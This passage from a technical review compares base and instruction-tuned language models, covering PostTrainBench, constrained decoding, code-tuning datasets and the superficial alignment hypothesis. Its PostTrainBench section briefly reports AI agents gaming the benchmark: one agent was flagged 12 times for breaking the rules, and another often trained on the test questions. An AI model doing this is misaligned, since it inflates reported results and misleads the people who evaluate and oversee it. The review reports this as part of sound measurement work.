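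The base models were tested with two kinds of prompt. The standard prompt put each question in a chat template, with ten worked examples for GSM8K and none for the other benchmarks. The second prompt used worked examples for every benchmark and no template. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the four models. The best agent overall was Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

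| Benchmark | Base, standard prompt | Base, examples and no template | Best agent overall | Official tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
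| HealthBench-Easy (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

The better prompt more than doubled the base models' scores in school mathematics and Python but barely changed their score in function calling. Some of the improvement probably came from dropping the chat template, since the standard GSM8K prompt already had ten examples. Format also caused problems outside function calling. With the standard prompt, the base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, a four-choice test where random guessing would give 25%.

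Three of the four prompted models scored zero on BFCL. One of them was Qwen3-4B-Base, which got 74.4% on GSM8K and 67.7% on HumanEval with examples in the prompt. A model that can write two-thirds of HumanEval's Python functions can surely copy a few numbers out of a sentence, so its zero suggests that its output systematically failed to match what the scorer accepts. A different prompt or a more lenient parser might have recovered many of these calls, so the result doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

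A few hours of tuning raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. Supervised tuning, which every agent used as its main method, almost certainly caused this gain. Rank and colleagues found reinforcement learning only in runs by Claude agents, and only on benchmarks such as AIME and GSM8K. But the agent that did so well on BFCL still scored below the prompted base models on GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that a model learns a format much faster than mathematics or programming.

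However, this one agent's scores are weak evidence for that. Its GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 19.3 points across runs, far more than the four points separating their average from the prompted models. The agent was also flagged 12 times for breaking the rules, and eight of those flags came from its HumanEval runs, of which there were only 12. If each of the eight was on a separate run, two-thirds of the scores in its HumanEval average are those of untrained models.

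Comparing the best agent on each benchmark is fairer. GPT-5.2 reached 55.9% on GSM8K and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 42.4% on HumanEval, both above the prompted base models. The best agent closed 89% of the gap between the prompted base model and the official tuned model on BFCL, 26% on GSM8K, 27% on HumanEval and none on AIME. The contrast between format and skill therefore still holds, although picking the best of more than 20 agents makes these gains look somewhat larger.

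Some of the gains on the coding test, HumanEval, may also have come from fixing the output format. Before tuning, Gemma-3-4B solved none of a sample of 20 problems, and it scored only 0.5% with examples in the prompt. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tuned it on 20,000 examples and raised the score to 28.7%, then reached 37.3% with two passes over 30,000 examples. Because the gain was so large and took under ten hours, the tuning seems more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have taught a new one.

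Tuning on one narrow task sometimes beat the official model, which has to be good at many other things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's tuned version. But the same agent averaged only 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. It often trained on the test questions because the public copy of the dataset labels them as training data, and the penalty for this probably explains part of the spread.

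These results may not carry over to larger models, because the four models tested have at most about 4 billion parameters. Rank and colleagues also kept the evaluation templates fixed to measure the effect of training rather than prompt design, whereas a developer who wants to avoid tuning would try many prompts and adapt the parser to the model. As on MT-Bench, the official models' lead reflects all of their post-training.

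### Grammar-constrained decoding

There is a way to guarantee the format without changing the weights. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program compiles the required format into a set of rules, keeps track of where the output stands in it, and works out at each step which tokens may come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as follows, slightly simplified here:

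$$p_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_C} p(v \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigns to the allowed tokens.

In the dice question, suppose the model gives 70% to a quotation mark, 18% to `0` and 12% to `6` after `"p": `. The rules require a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark and $Z_t$ is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. The probability of `0` rises to 60% and that of `6` to 40%. The model can no longer write `"60%"`, but it may well write `60`. If the format is a single JSON object, the mask also makes the model stop, because it allows only the end token after the last bracket.

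Agents need something more flexible, since they mix ordinary text with calls to many different functions. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe a program that lets the model write freely until it produces the opening marker of a call. The rules for that function's arguments then apply until the call is complete, and the model goes back to free text. They tested it on BFCL with four Llama models, with these results in percent:

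| Model | Valid format, no mask | Correct calls, no mask | Correct calls with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1 | 6.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7 | 33.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9 | 45.6 | 86.4 |

With the mask, every call had a valid format. The 3-billion-parameter model then made more correct calls than the 70-billion-parameter model did without it, so many of the larger model's errors were in format. But many valid calls were still wrong, about two-thirds of them for the smallest model and about one in seven for the largest. The published results don't specify whether these were base or tuned Llama models, so they are limited evidence on whether a mask can replace instruction tuning.

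### What a valid format leaves unsolved

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks and separated form from content. Without a mask, 78.6% to 100% of a model's outputs fitted the required schema, the formal description of the fields and their types. With a mask, every model reached 100%. Two models had copied prices from a receipt as text, like the `"60%"` above, and with the mask they output the correct numbers.

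Other mistakes remained. One task called for a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema allowed only one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one masking program and received full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The mask ensured that the model produced an email, but not that the email had meaningful content. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 tasks, but the examples clearly show where the method stops working.

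Masking can also make a model call a function when it shouldn't. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models a list of ten functions and asked them to name the right one, or answer "None" if nothing fitted. Restricting the output to those eleven answers improved the choice of function in every comparison. But on questions where no function fitted, correct refusals fell clearly in four of six comparisons, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case. "None" was always an allowed answer, so a faulty grammar didn't cause the drop.

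Lee also looked at 698 cases in which the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the original output contained no readable answer. The mask mostly made answers readable, and there was little sign that it improved the model's judgement.

A mask that enforces an output format can block function calls altogether if it is applied too early. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated an agent that stopped using its tools whenever its final answer had to follow a JSON schema, although tool use and the schema each worked alone. The software applied the schema from the first token, and the marker that opens a function call isn't valid JSON. The model therefore could never call a function, and it filled in the answer without looking anything up. The researchers solved the problem by letting the model finish its function calls first and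 applying the schema only to the final answer.

### Does a strict format make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, drew attention to the drop in accuracy when models have to answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed the mask, which blocks tokens that would break the format. Because the mask works one token at a time, it can push a model into output it would otherwise have avoided. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives the example of a model writing a number that contains a comma. If the mask blocks the comma, the model may write 890000 instead of the number it had begun.

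Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking invalid tokens. They gave six open models mathematics, science and logic problems and asked for answers in formats such as JSON and XML. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking lowered it by another 1.6 points, although it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

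The models probably lost accuracy because they showed less of their working. Structured answers were shorter than free ones in 71% of comparisons, and answers were most likely to turn from right to wrong where the length changed most. All six models had already been instruction-tuned, so ordinary tuning doesn't remove the loss. Three recent commercial models showed almost no loss when asked for a format without a mask. Their developers may have trained them specifically for structured output, but outsiders can't check this.

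Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mask itself is harmless under the right conditions. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the grammar allows the correct answer $Y^*$. Masking then changes its probability to

$$p_C(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where each $Z_t$ is taken along the correct answer. No $Z_t$ can be greater than 1, so the correct answer becomes more likely or stays as likely as before. In tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, rules about content helped more consistently than rules about brackets and quotation marks, with gains of up to 17.4%. One such rule limited the answer to exactly four letters in a task about the last letters of four names.

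The proof doesn't contradict the 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured. Their models often had to put the reasoning inside the structured output, where a mask can change the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the mask's effect is unpredictable in that case.

The practical solution is to let the model reason in free text and impose the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer in the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. A base model could do the same, with a few examples to start its reasoning and a mask to enforce the format of the final answer or function call. Comparing this set-up with a tuned version of the same model on BFCL would show how much of the 83-point gap in PostTrainBench is due to format alone.

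## What does instruction tuning add in coding?

When a model writes a whole program in one response, instruction tuning improves the form of the output and the correctness of the code. Which improvement is larger depends on the test and the training data. The evidence is stronger here than for chat because test suites check the code by running it.

### From continuing a file to answering a request

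Pretraining on code uses mostly finished files. From these, a model learns that a function called `read_orders` probably opens a file, and that a loop over rows probably does something with each row. This trains the model to write the second half of a file when a programmer supplies the first.

A request such as "I have a spreadsheet of orders, tell me which shop sold the most last month" contains no function name or list of inputs. The model has to work out how to read the dates, what to do with blank rows and which libraries to import, then write one complete program and stop.

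Few source files begin with a sentence like that, but some other documents do. Programmers label each saved change to a project, called a commit, with a short message. In *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance Seed (2025) pretrained a model partly on about 100 billion tokens of commits, with each message placed before its code change. In *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, the IQuest Coder Team (2026) added 66 million instruction samples to pretraining.

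Each HumanEval problem supplies the start of the function, so solving it is closer to continuing a file than to answering a request. HumanEval scores therefore probably understate how much instruction tuning helps with a request written only in plain English.

### WizardCoder and Evol-Instruct

Lin and colleagues based their exception for coding on *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023). In mid-2023 there were good open base models for code but few good datasets for tuning them. General instruction data could even make a model worse at coding. Lin and colleagues cite one such dataset that lowered Llama-13B's score on a coding test from 26.6% to 13.4%.

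Luo and colleagues started with Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 fairly simple programming tasks with answers. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the tasks to make them harder, a method called Evol-Instruct. Each rewriting prompt used one of five methods:

- Add a new constraint, in about ten words.
- Replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one.
- Add reasoning steps, if the task needs only a few.
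- Include a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference.
- Set stricter limits on time or memory, but only occasionally.

For example, the task of adding 1 to every number in a list might become adding 1 to every second number without creating a new list. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. After each round, the researchers tuned a model on the new tasks and all the earlier ones, then tested it on separate problems. They stopped when the model's score fell.

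The final dataset had about 78,000 examples. Training took only 200 updates of 512 examples each, or about 1.3 passes through the data. The table shows pass@1 in percent on HumanEval and on MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Austin and colleagues introduced in 2021.

| Base model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | MBPP before | MBPP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 15 billion parameters | 33.6 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 51.8 |
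| CodeLlama-Python, 34 billion | 53.7 | 71.5 | 56.2 | 61.2 |

The harder tasks account for part of the HumanEval gain. With roughly 20,000 examples each, StarCoder scored 45.7% after training on the original tasks and between 51.2% and 56.1% after training on a single round of rewritten ones. The original tasks alone raised its score by about 12 points, though the two scoring methods differ slightly. GPT-4 rated the rewritten tasks no more similar to the HumanEval problems than the originals, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

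Luo and colleagues also ran the rewriting rounds with CodeLlama-Instruct, an open model that scored only 41.5% on HumanEval. The 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder still reached 70.1%, compared with 73.2% in the same test when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. WizardCoder outscored CodeLlama-Instruct by almost 30 points, so it probably had much of its programming ability before instruction tuning, rather than learning it all from GPT-3.5. However, the original 20,000 tasks came from an OpenAI model, so the test didn't rule out all help from a stronger model.

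These results show that the tuning data worked, but they are weak evidence that tuning was necessary. The main comparison doesn't include a base model with a carefully designed prompt, and PostTrainBench later found that a better prompt more than doubled the HumanEval scores of small base models.

In 2023, 71.5% on HumanEval was higher than the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but by 2025 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, had reached 92.7%. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) describes both HumanEval and MBPP as saturated. The Qwen model, however, solved only 20.9% of the hard problems in BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that require functions from many different libraries. Reports on the newest coding models, such as *IQuest-Q1* (2026), concentrate on fixing bugs, adding features and generating whole repositories.

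### Training data checked by running it

GPT-3.5 wrote WizardCoder's answers, and some of them were presumably wrong. Code has an advantage over most other text here, because a program can run each answer and discard the ones that fail. Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, used this to build a dataset with no stronger model at all. The base model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, wrote everything:

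1. The researchers selected 250,000 well-documented Python functions from public code.
2. The model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching.
3. It wrote a new task from those concepts, at a randomly chosen level of difficulty. A prompt with worked examples showed it how.
4. It wrote several answers to each task, each with its own tests.
5. A program ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and kept one passing answer per task at random.

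SelfCodeAlign produced 74,000 examples. Training the same base model on them raised its pass@1 from 45.7% to 67.1% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. The model reached 59.1% when trained on the same number of examples generated by GPT-3.5 with the Evol-Instruct method, and 65.9% when trained on GPT-4o's unchecked answers to the SelfCodeAlign tasks.

Wei and colleagues then varied the answers on a smaller set of tasks. This experiment provides some of the best evidence on what models learn from instruction tuning.

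| Answers used for training | Number of examples | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 45.7 |
| Only answers that failed their tests | 15,600 | 57.9 |
| Random answers, 24% of which passed | 15,600 | 61.6 |
| Only answers that passed | 15,600 | 65.2 |

Training only on failed answers gave 12.2 of the 19.5 points. The model can hardly have learned correct programming from them, so most of this gain must come from learning how to respond to a task. The other 7.3 points depended on the answers being right. This split is approximate, because a program that fails one test may be mostly correct, and the model also wrote the tests, some of which were probably wrong.

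The gains were much smaller on other tests. With the full dataset, scores rose by 7.4 points on EvoEval, a set of rewritten HumanEval problems, 6.7 on data science tasks, 1.6 on recent programming contest problems and 0.6 on editing existing code. A general improvement in programming should have raised scores more evenly, so this model learned much less than its 21-point gain on HumanEval+ suggests.

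Later projects have kept the basic method but tried to discard fewer tasks. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates three solution-and-test pairs for each task, keeps the first pair that passes and drops the task if none does. ByteDance found that filtering removed many of the hardest tasks, because models get those wrong most often. It therefore had the model revise each failed solution until it passed or no attempts were left.

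*Genetic Instruct* (2024) points out that code can't always be executed, because it may need missing software or belong to a much larger project. Its pipeline only checks that the code parses, then uses another model to judge whether it is correct. Checked training data is therefore easiest to produce for short, self-contained programs, which are also what HumanEval and MBPP test.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

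*Seed-Coder* includes scores for several base models and their official tuned versions. Each cell below gives the base model's score first and the tuned model's second, in percent. MBPP+ is MBPP with about 35 times as many tests.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 47.6 / 74.4 | 39.6 / 71.3 | 70.2 / 74.9 | 56.6 / 65.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 66.5 / 83.5 | 63.4 / 78.7 | 79.9 / 79.1 | 70.4 / 69.0 |
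| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0 / 88.4 | 67.1 / 84.1 | 79.4 / 83.5 | 68.3 / 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 83.5 / 89.6 | 75.6 / 87.2 | 83.6 / 86.2 | 69.8 / 72.8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4 / 84.8 | 68.3 / 78.7 | 82.0 / 85.2 | 69.0 / 71.2 |

The prompt formats differ. Seed-Coder's base model has no chat template, so it received an ordinary completion prompt. ByteDance trained the tuned version on about 3 million examples in a chat format, followed by preference training on about 20,000 pairs of answers. The Qwen base models received the chat template that Alibaba had released with them, which is unusual for base models. ByteDance found that using it raised their HumanEval and MBPP scores significantly. Using the template changed no weights, so that part of the usual gap between base and tuned Qwen models came only from format. The gain also suggests that these base models had seen chat-formatted data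 before their official tuning.

Tuning helped much more on HumanEval than on MBPP. OpenCoder gained 17 points on HumanEval and lost almost a point on MBPP, although both consist of short Python functions. WizardCoder shows the same pattern. Tuning may have fixed something about how the models handled HumanEval's prompts, or the tuning data may have resembled HumanEval more than MBPP. Either explanation fits these results much better than a general gain in programming skill.

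The gap is also small for the strongest base models. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder's base model was 7.4 points behind its instruction-tuned version, while DeepSeek-Coder's was 26.8 behind. The small gap is partly a ceiling effect, since a base model at 83.5% has little room to improve. Still, anyone judging by 2023 models would overestimate the need for tuning on short functions today.

### How much of the gap is format?

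To separate format errors from incorrect code, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined failed programs from base and tuned versions of two model families in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*. They gave both versions the same completion prompt. For each model and test, they sorted 50 failures by cause. Some outputs contained unnecessary code, such as an extra function. Others mixed ordinary prose into the program, which stopped it from running. The rest looked like proper code but did the wrong thing or were incomplete.

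Combining these samples with the pass rates gives a rough breakdown for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in rounded percentages of all problems. In ClassEval, the model must write a missing method in a class (a group of related functions).

| Test and model | Passed | Failed on form | Failed on logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, base | 36 | 37 | 27 |
| ClassEval, tuned | 58 | 23 | 18 |
| BigCodeBench, base | 40 | 2 | 58 |
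| BigCodeBench, tuned | 47 | 3 | 50 |

About two-thirds of the tuned model's advantage on ClassEval came from fewer formatting failures, while all of its advantage on BigCodeBench came from better logic. The estimated shares could be off by as much as 14 percentage points because each sample had only 50 failures, and a badly formatted program may also contain a logical error. But the difference between the two tests is too large to be due to sampling error.

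On ClassEval, prose in the output accounted for 52% of the base model's failures and only 6% of the tuned model's, but the share caused by unnecessary code rose from 6% to 48%. A program that trims the output could fix some failed answers from both models, so part of the remaining difference between them depends on how well it trims.

Chang and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on public data. Training on about 3,750 examples took 20 minutes and raised its ClassEval score from 35.9% to 50.5%, close to the improvement one would expect from fixing the form alone. Its BigCodeBench score fell from 39.7% to 38.0%, and to 27.9% after training on the full 185,000 examples, whereas Alibaba's own post-training had raised that score by almost 7 points. A little tuning on almost any coding data seems to fix the form, but improving the logic requires the right data and probably a lot more of it.

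The gain in logic may not appear in every model, since tuning made no statistically significant difference to DeepSeek-Coder's BigCodeBench results at any of three sizes. Developers now tune models on enough data that they could plausibly learn new skills. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* describes supervised tuning on nearly as many tokens as pretraining, with the explicit aim of adding task-specific knowledge. At that scale, pretraining and instruction tuning differ little in what the model can learn from them.

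### Where a base model is enough: filling in missing code

Code editors often suggest the next few words or lines while a programmer types. The programmer hasn't made a request and wants code that fits at the cursor, without any explanation. There is often code after the cursor too, which an ordinary left-to-right prompt would leave out.

Developers prepare base models for this with fill-in-the-middle training. A program splits a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle to the last position, with special markers between the parts. The model learns to predict the middle by ordinary next-token prediction, with the code from both sides in its context. ByteDance rearranged half of its documents this way in the main part of pretraining. In an editor, the code before and after the cursor serves as the beginning and the end, and the model writes the code between them.

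Instruction tuning often makes models worse at filling in missing code. On SAFIM, which tests this with missing blocks and conditions in four programming languages, Chang and colleagues found that tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 69.7% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-Coder-33B from 64.3% to 11.0%. They used fill-in-the-middle markers for both the base and tuned versions. For a smaller DeepSeek model, unnecessary code rose from 10% of the sampled failures to 58% after tuning. On HumanEval Infilling, which removes a line from a HumanEval solution, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 73.3% to 54.9%. Their results for the two smaller DeepSeek models on that test are unreliable because the overall pass rates and the problem-by-problem counts show opposite effects.

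Asking a tuned model in plain English to fill the gap also works poorly. In *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct filled in 47.1% of missing single lines correctly, or 53.3% when its output was trimmed to one line. After tuning on about a million examples of this task, it reached 91.6% without trimming. The base model reached 89.3% after the same tuning. An instruction-tuned model can therefore infill well, but its tuning data has to include infilling.

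After that training, trimming the model's output did more harm than good. In one example, the model filled a one-line gap with five lines of working code, which would have broken if cut to one line. Output for gaps that began or ended partway through a line still needed trimming, because the model tended to repeat code from either side of the gap.

A base model that already has fill-in-the-middle training needs no instruction tuning for everyday code suggestions, and it can be very small. According to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the half-billion-parameter base model scored 77.7% on filling in missing code in three languages, compared with 88.3% for a model 64 times its size. Speed matters in an editor, so the small model may well be the better choice. If the programmer instead asks for a whole function in a comment, the tuned version usually does better, as it did on ClassEval.

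## What does instruction tuning add in mathematics?

About a hundred tuning examples teach a base model the expected form of a mathematical answer. Accuracy keeps rising with thousands more, because the model makes fewer reasoning mistakes. But a strong recent base model can solve most school problems with only a short prompt. Some published gaps between base and tuned models probably come from how researchers sampled and scored the answers.

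### MAmmoTH: solutions in words and in code

Lin and colleagues based their exception for mathematics on MAmmoTH. They had tried a longer URIAL prompt with eight examples, including a mathematics problem, but published only its average scores across all question types.

In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama (Llama 2 with further training on code) on 260,000 problems with worked solutions. Some solutions explain each step in words (a chain of thought), and others are short Python programs that compute the answer. GPT-4 wrote many of the programs, and the researchers discarded those whose output didn't match the known answer.

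Reasoning in words and writing programs fail on different problems. A model that reasons in words has to do every calculation itself, one token at a time, and can easily make a mistake solving a quadratic equation. If it writes a program, it only has to set up the calculation, and Python computes the answer exactly. But a program is little help in translating "some CEO is wealthier than everyone" into formal logic, because there is nothing to compute. The tuned model therefore tried a program first and answered in words if the program didn't run. This fallback doesn't help when a program runs but gives a wrong answer.

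The table shows what each kind of solution did for Llama-2-7B, in percent. AQuA and MMLU-Math are multiple-choice tests.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | MMLU-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.6 | 2.5 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| Solutions in words | 49.2 | 9.9 | 42.2 | 39.8 |
| Programs | 50.8 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.6 | 31.5 | 44.5 | 42.6 |

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, training on solutions written in words added 7 points, and training on solutions written as programs added 26. Much of MAmmoTH's gain on MATH came from using Python for the calculations, which the base model in this table couldn't do. On the multiple-choice tests, training on programs alone slightly lowered the scores.

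Code Llama allows a fairer comparison, because Yue and colleagues prompted its base models to write programs too. They tried prompts with no worked examples and with eight, and kept the higher score. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% on GSM8K and 13.0% on MATH. After tuning, it scored 58.8% and 32.1% using programs alone. The 34-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 23.1% to 42.8% on MATH. This is better evidence than *WizardCoder* offered for coding, since the base models were given worked examples and could also write programs. The gains could still reflect better-formed programs as well as better mathematics.

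The gains also depended heavily on the training problems. Tuning Llama-2-7B on GSM8K problems alone raised its GSM8K score to 56.6% but lowered its AQuA score from 30.3% to 24.4%. That score rose sharply, to 46.9%, only when the researchers added AQuA's own training problems. Training on solutions written as programs helped more with new material than training on solutions in words. On the Mathematics test, which had no counterpart in the training data, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 6.0% to 46.7% with programs but only to 9.5% with words.

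These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, the 34-billion-parameter MAmmoTH model scored 43.6% on MATH, narrowly beating the 42.5% that GPT-4 scored when it worked in words. Today's base models start much higher. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues found that the base version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 93.8% of a 500-problem selection from MATH when allowed 20 attempts at each.

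### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to state the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model picks up its knowledge and many ways of writing in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning the way of writing that suits an assistant.

If tuning only selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Most came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 new prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer this model's answers to those from the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

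The hypothesis is still influential, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective on what supervised tuning does. But LIMA's main evidence is human preferences, and people can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies of this kind show only that superficial methods work to some degree, without measuring how much of tuning's effect is superficial.

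The hypothesis also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. A model might get all of its mathematical ability from pretraining and still need thousands of examples before it uses that ability reliably.

### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough on tasks with right and wrong answers. In mathematics, they tuned base models on 100 to 7,500 problems from GSM8K's training set and measured their accuracy on its test set. Accuracy rose with the number of examples along a power law:

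$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Since $1/b$ is less than 1, each additional example helps less than the one before. The accuracies below are calculated from the published constants.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36 | 48 | 62 |
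| Mistral-7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 21 | 33 | 49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 10 | 15 | 22 |

Using ten times as many examples multiplies Llama-3-8B's accuracy by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35. Doubling its accuracy takes about 200 times as many. Extra examples helped much less in coding, where $b$ was 23.43 for the same model, so ten times the data raised its score by only about 10%. The law can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts more than 100% accuracy for Llama-3-8B beyond about 280,000 examples, but there is no sign of a plateau at 1,000 examples.

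Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the wrong answers by type of error, allowing more than one label per answer. For example, in one training problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The reference solution calculates 24 for May, adds it to 48, and writes the total, 72, after four hash signs. Leaving out the hash signs would be a format error, giving 24 as the final answer would be a reasoning error, and writing 48 + 24 = 62 would be an arithmetic error.

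Format errors fell quickly with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew to the full set. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts the format result but doesn't explain the improvement in reasoning and arithmetic. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best.

The paper leaves open whether the models learned to reason better or learned to apply reasoning they already had. Its tests can't settle this, or show whether a prompt would have worked as well as tuning. The prompts included no worked examples, to isolate the effect of tuning, so the comparison starts from a base model without the help it needs most.

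Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K mathematics problems. The chat model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o could judge their answers on more than correctness, it chose the chat model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

Some of the 32-point gap in accuracy may be due to format, because LIMA's examples don't teach the layout that GSM8K answers use and the scorer may have missed some correct answers. The GSM8K training problems also closely resemble the test problems. But the judge's preference is a serious problem for any study that relies on a model's ratings, including the one that first supported URIAL. The problem doesn't arise on every task, since the same judge usually preferred the more accurate model on questions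 that required combining two facts.

### How much information does a model need?

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate over this hypothesis lacks a definition. Some researchers point to how few examples tuning needs, others to how few weights it has to change, and Lin and colleagues to a prompt that changes no weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare all three on one scale, the length of a computer program.

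They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a trained model, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, excluding the weights. Without a model, a program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, since it would need code for understanding English and planning a solution. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model.

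No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. But any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on the complexity, so the researchers built three kinds and measured them:

- One kind contains a compressed prompt, which it places before each question.
- Another contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- The third contains an adapter, a small set of added weights that the researchers have already trained. It attaches the adapter to the model.

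The model does the compression, using about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which it gives probability $p$. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. An example that the model predicts well therefore adds few bits. A standard adapter adds 16 bits for each added weight. Python and its libraries add none.

Only the finished program counts, not the work of finding it. The researchers trained their adapters on about 395,000 problems derived from GSM8K's training set, but an adapter's program includes only the resulting weights.

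With no examples or tuning, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. The table shows the scores they reached with longer programs. The last three rows are roughly the best scores the researchers could get from each model.

| Base model | Program length | GSM8K accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 545 bytes | 72.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | about 150 kilobytes | 78.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | about 625 kilobytes | 67.6 |
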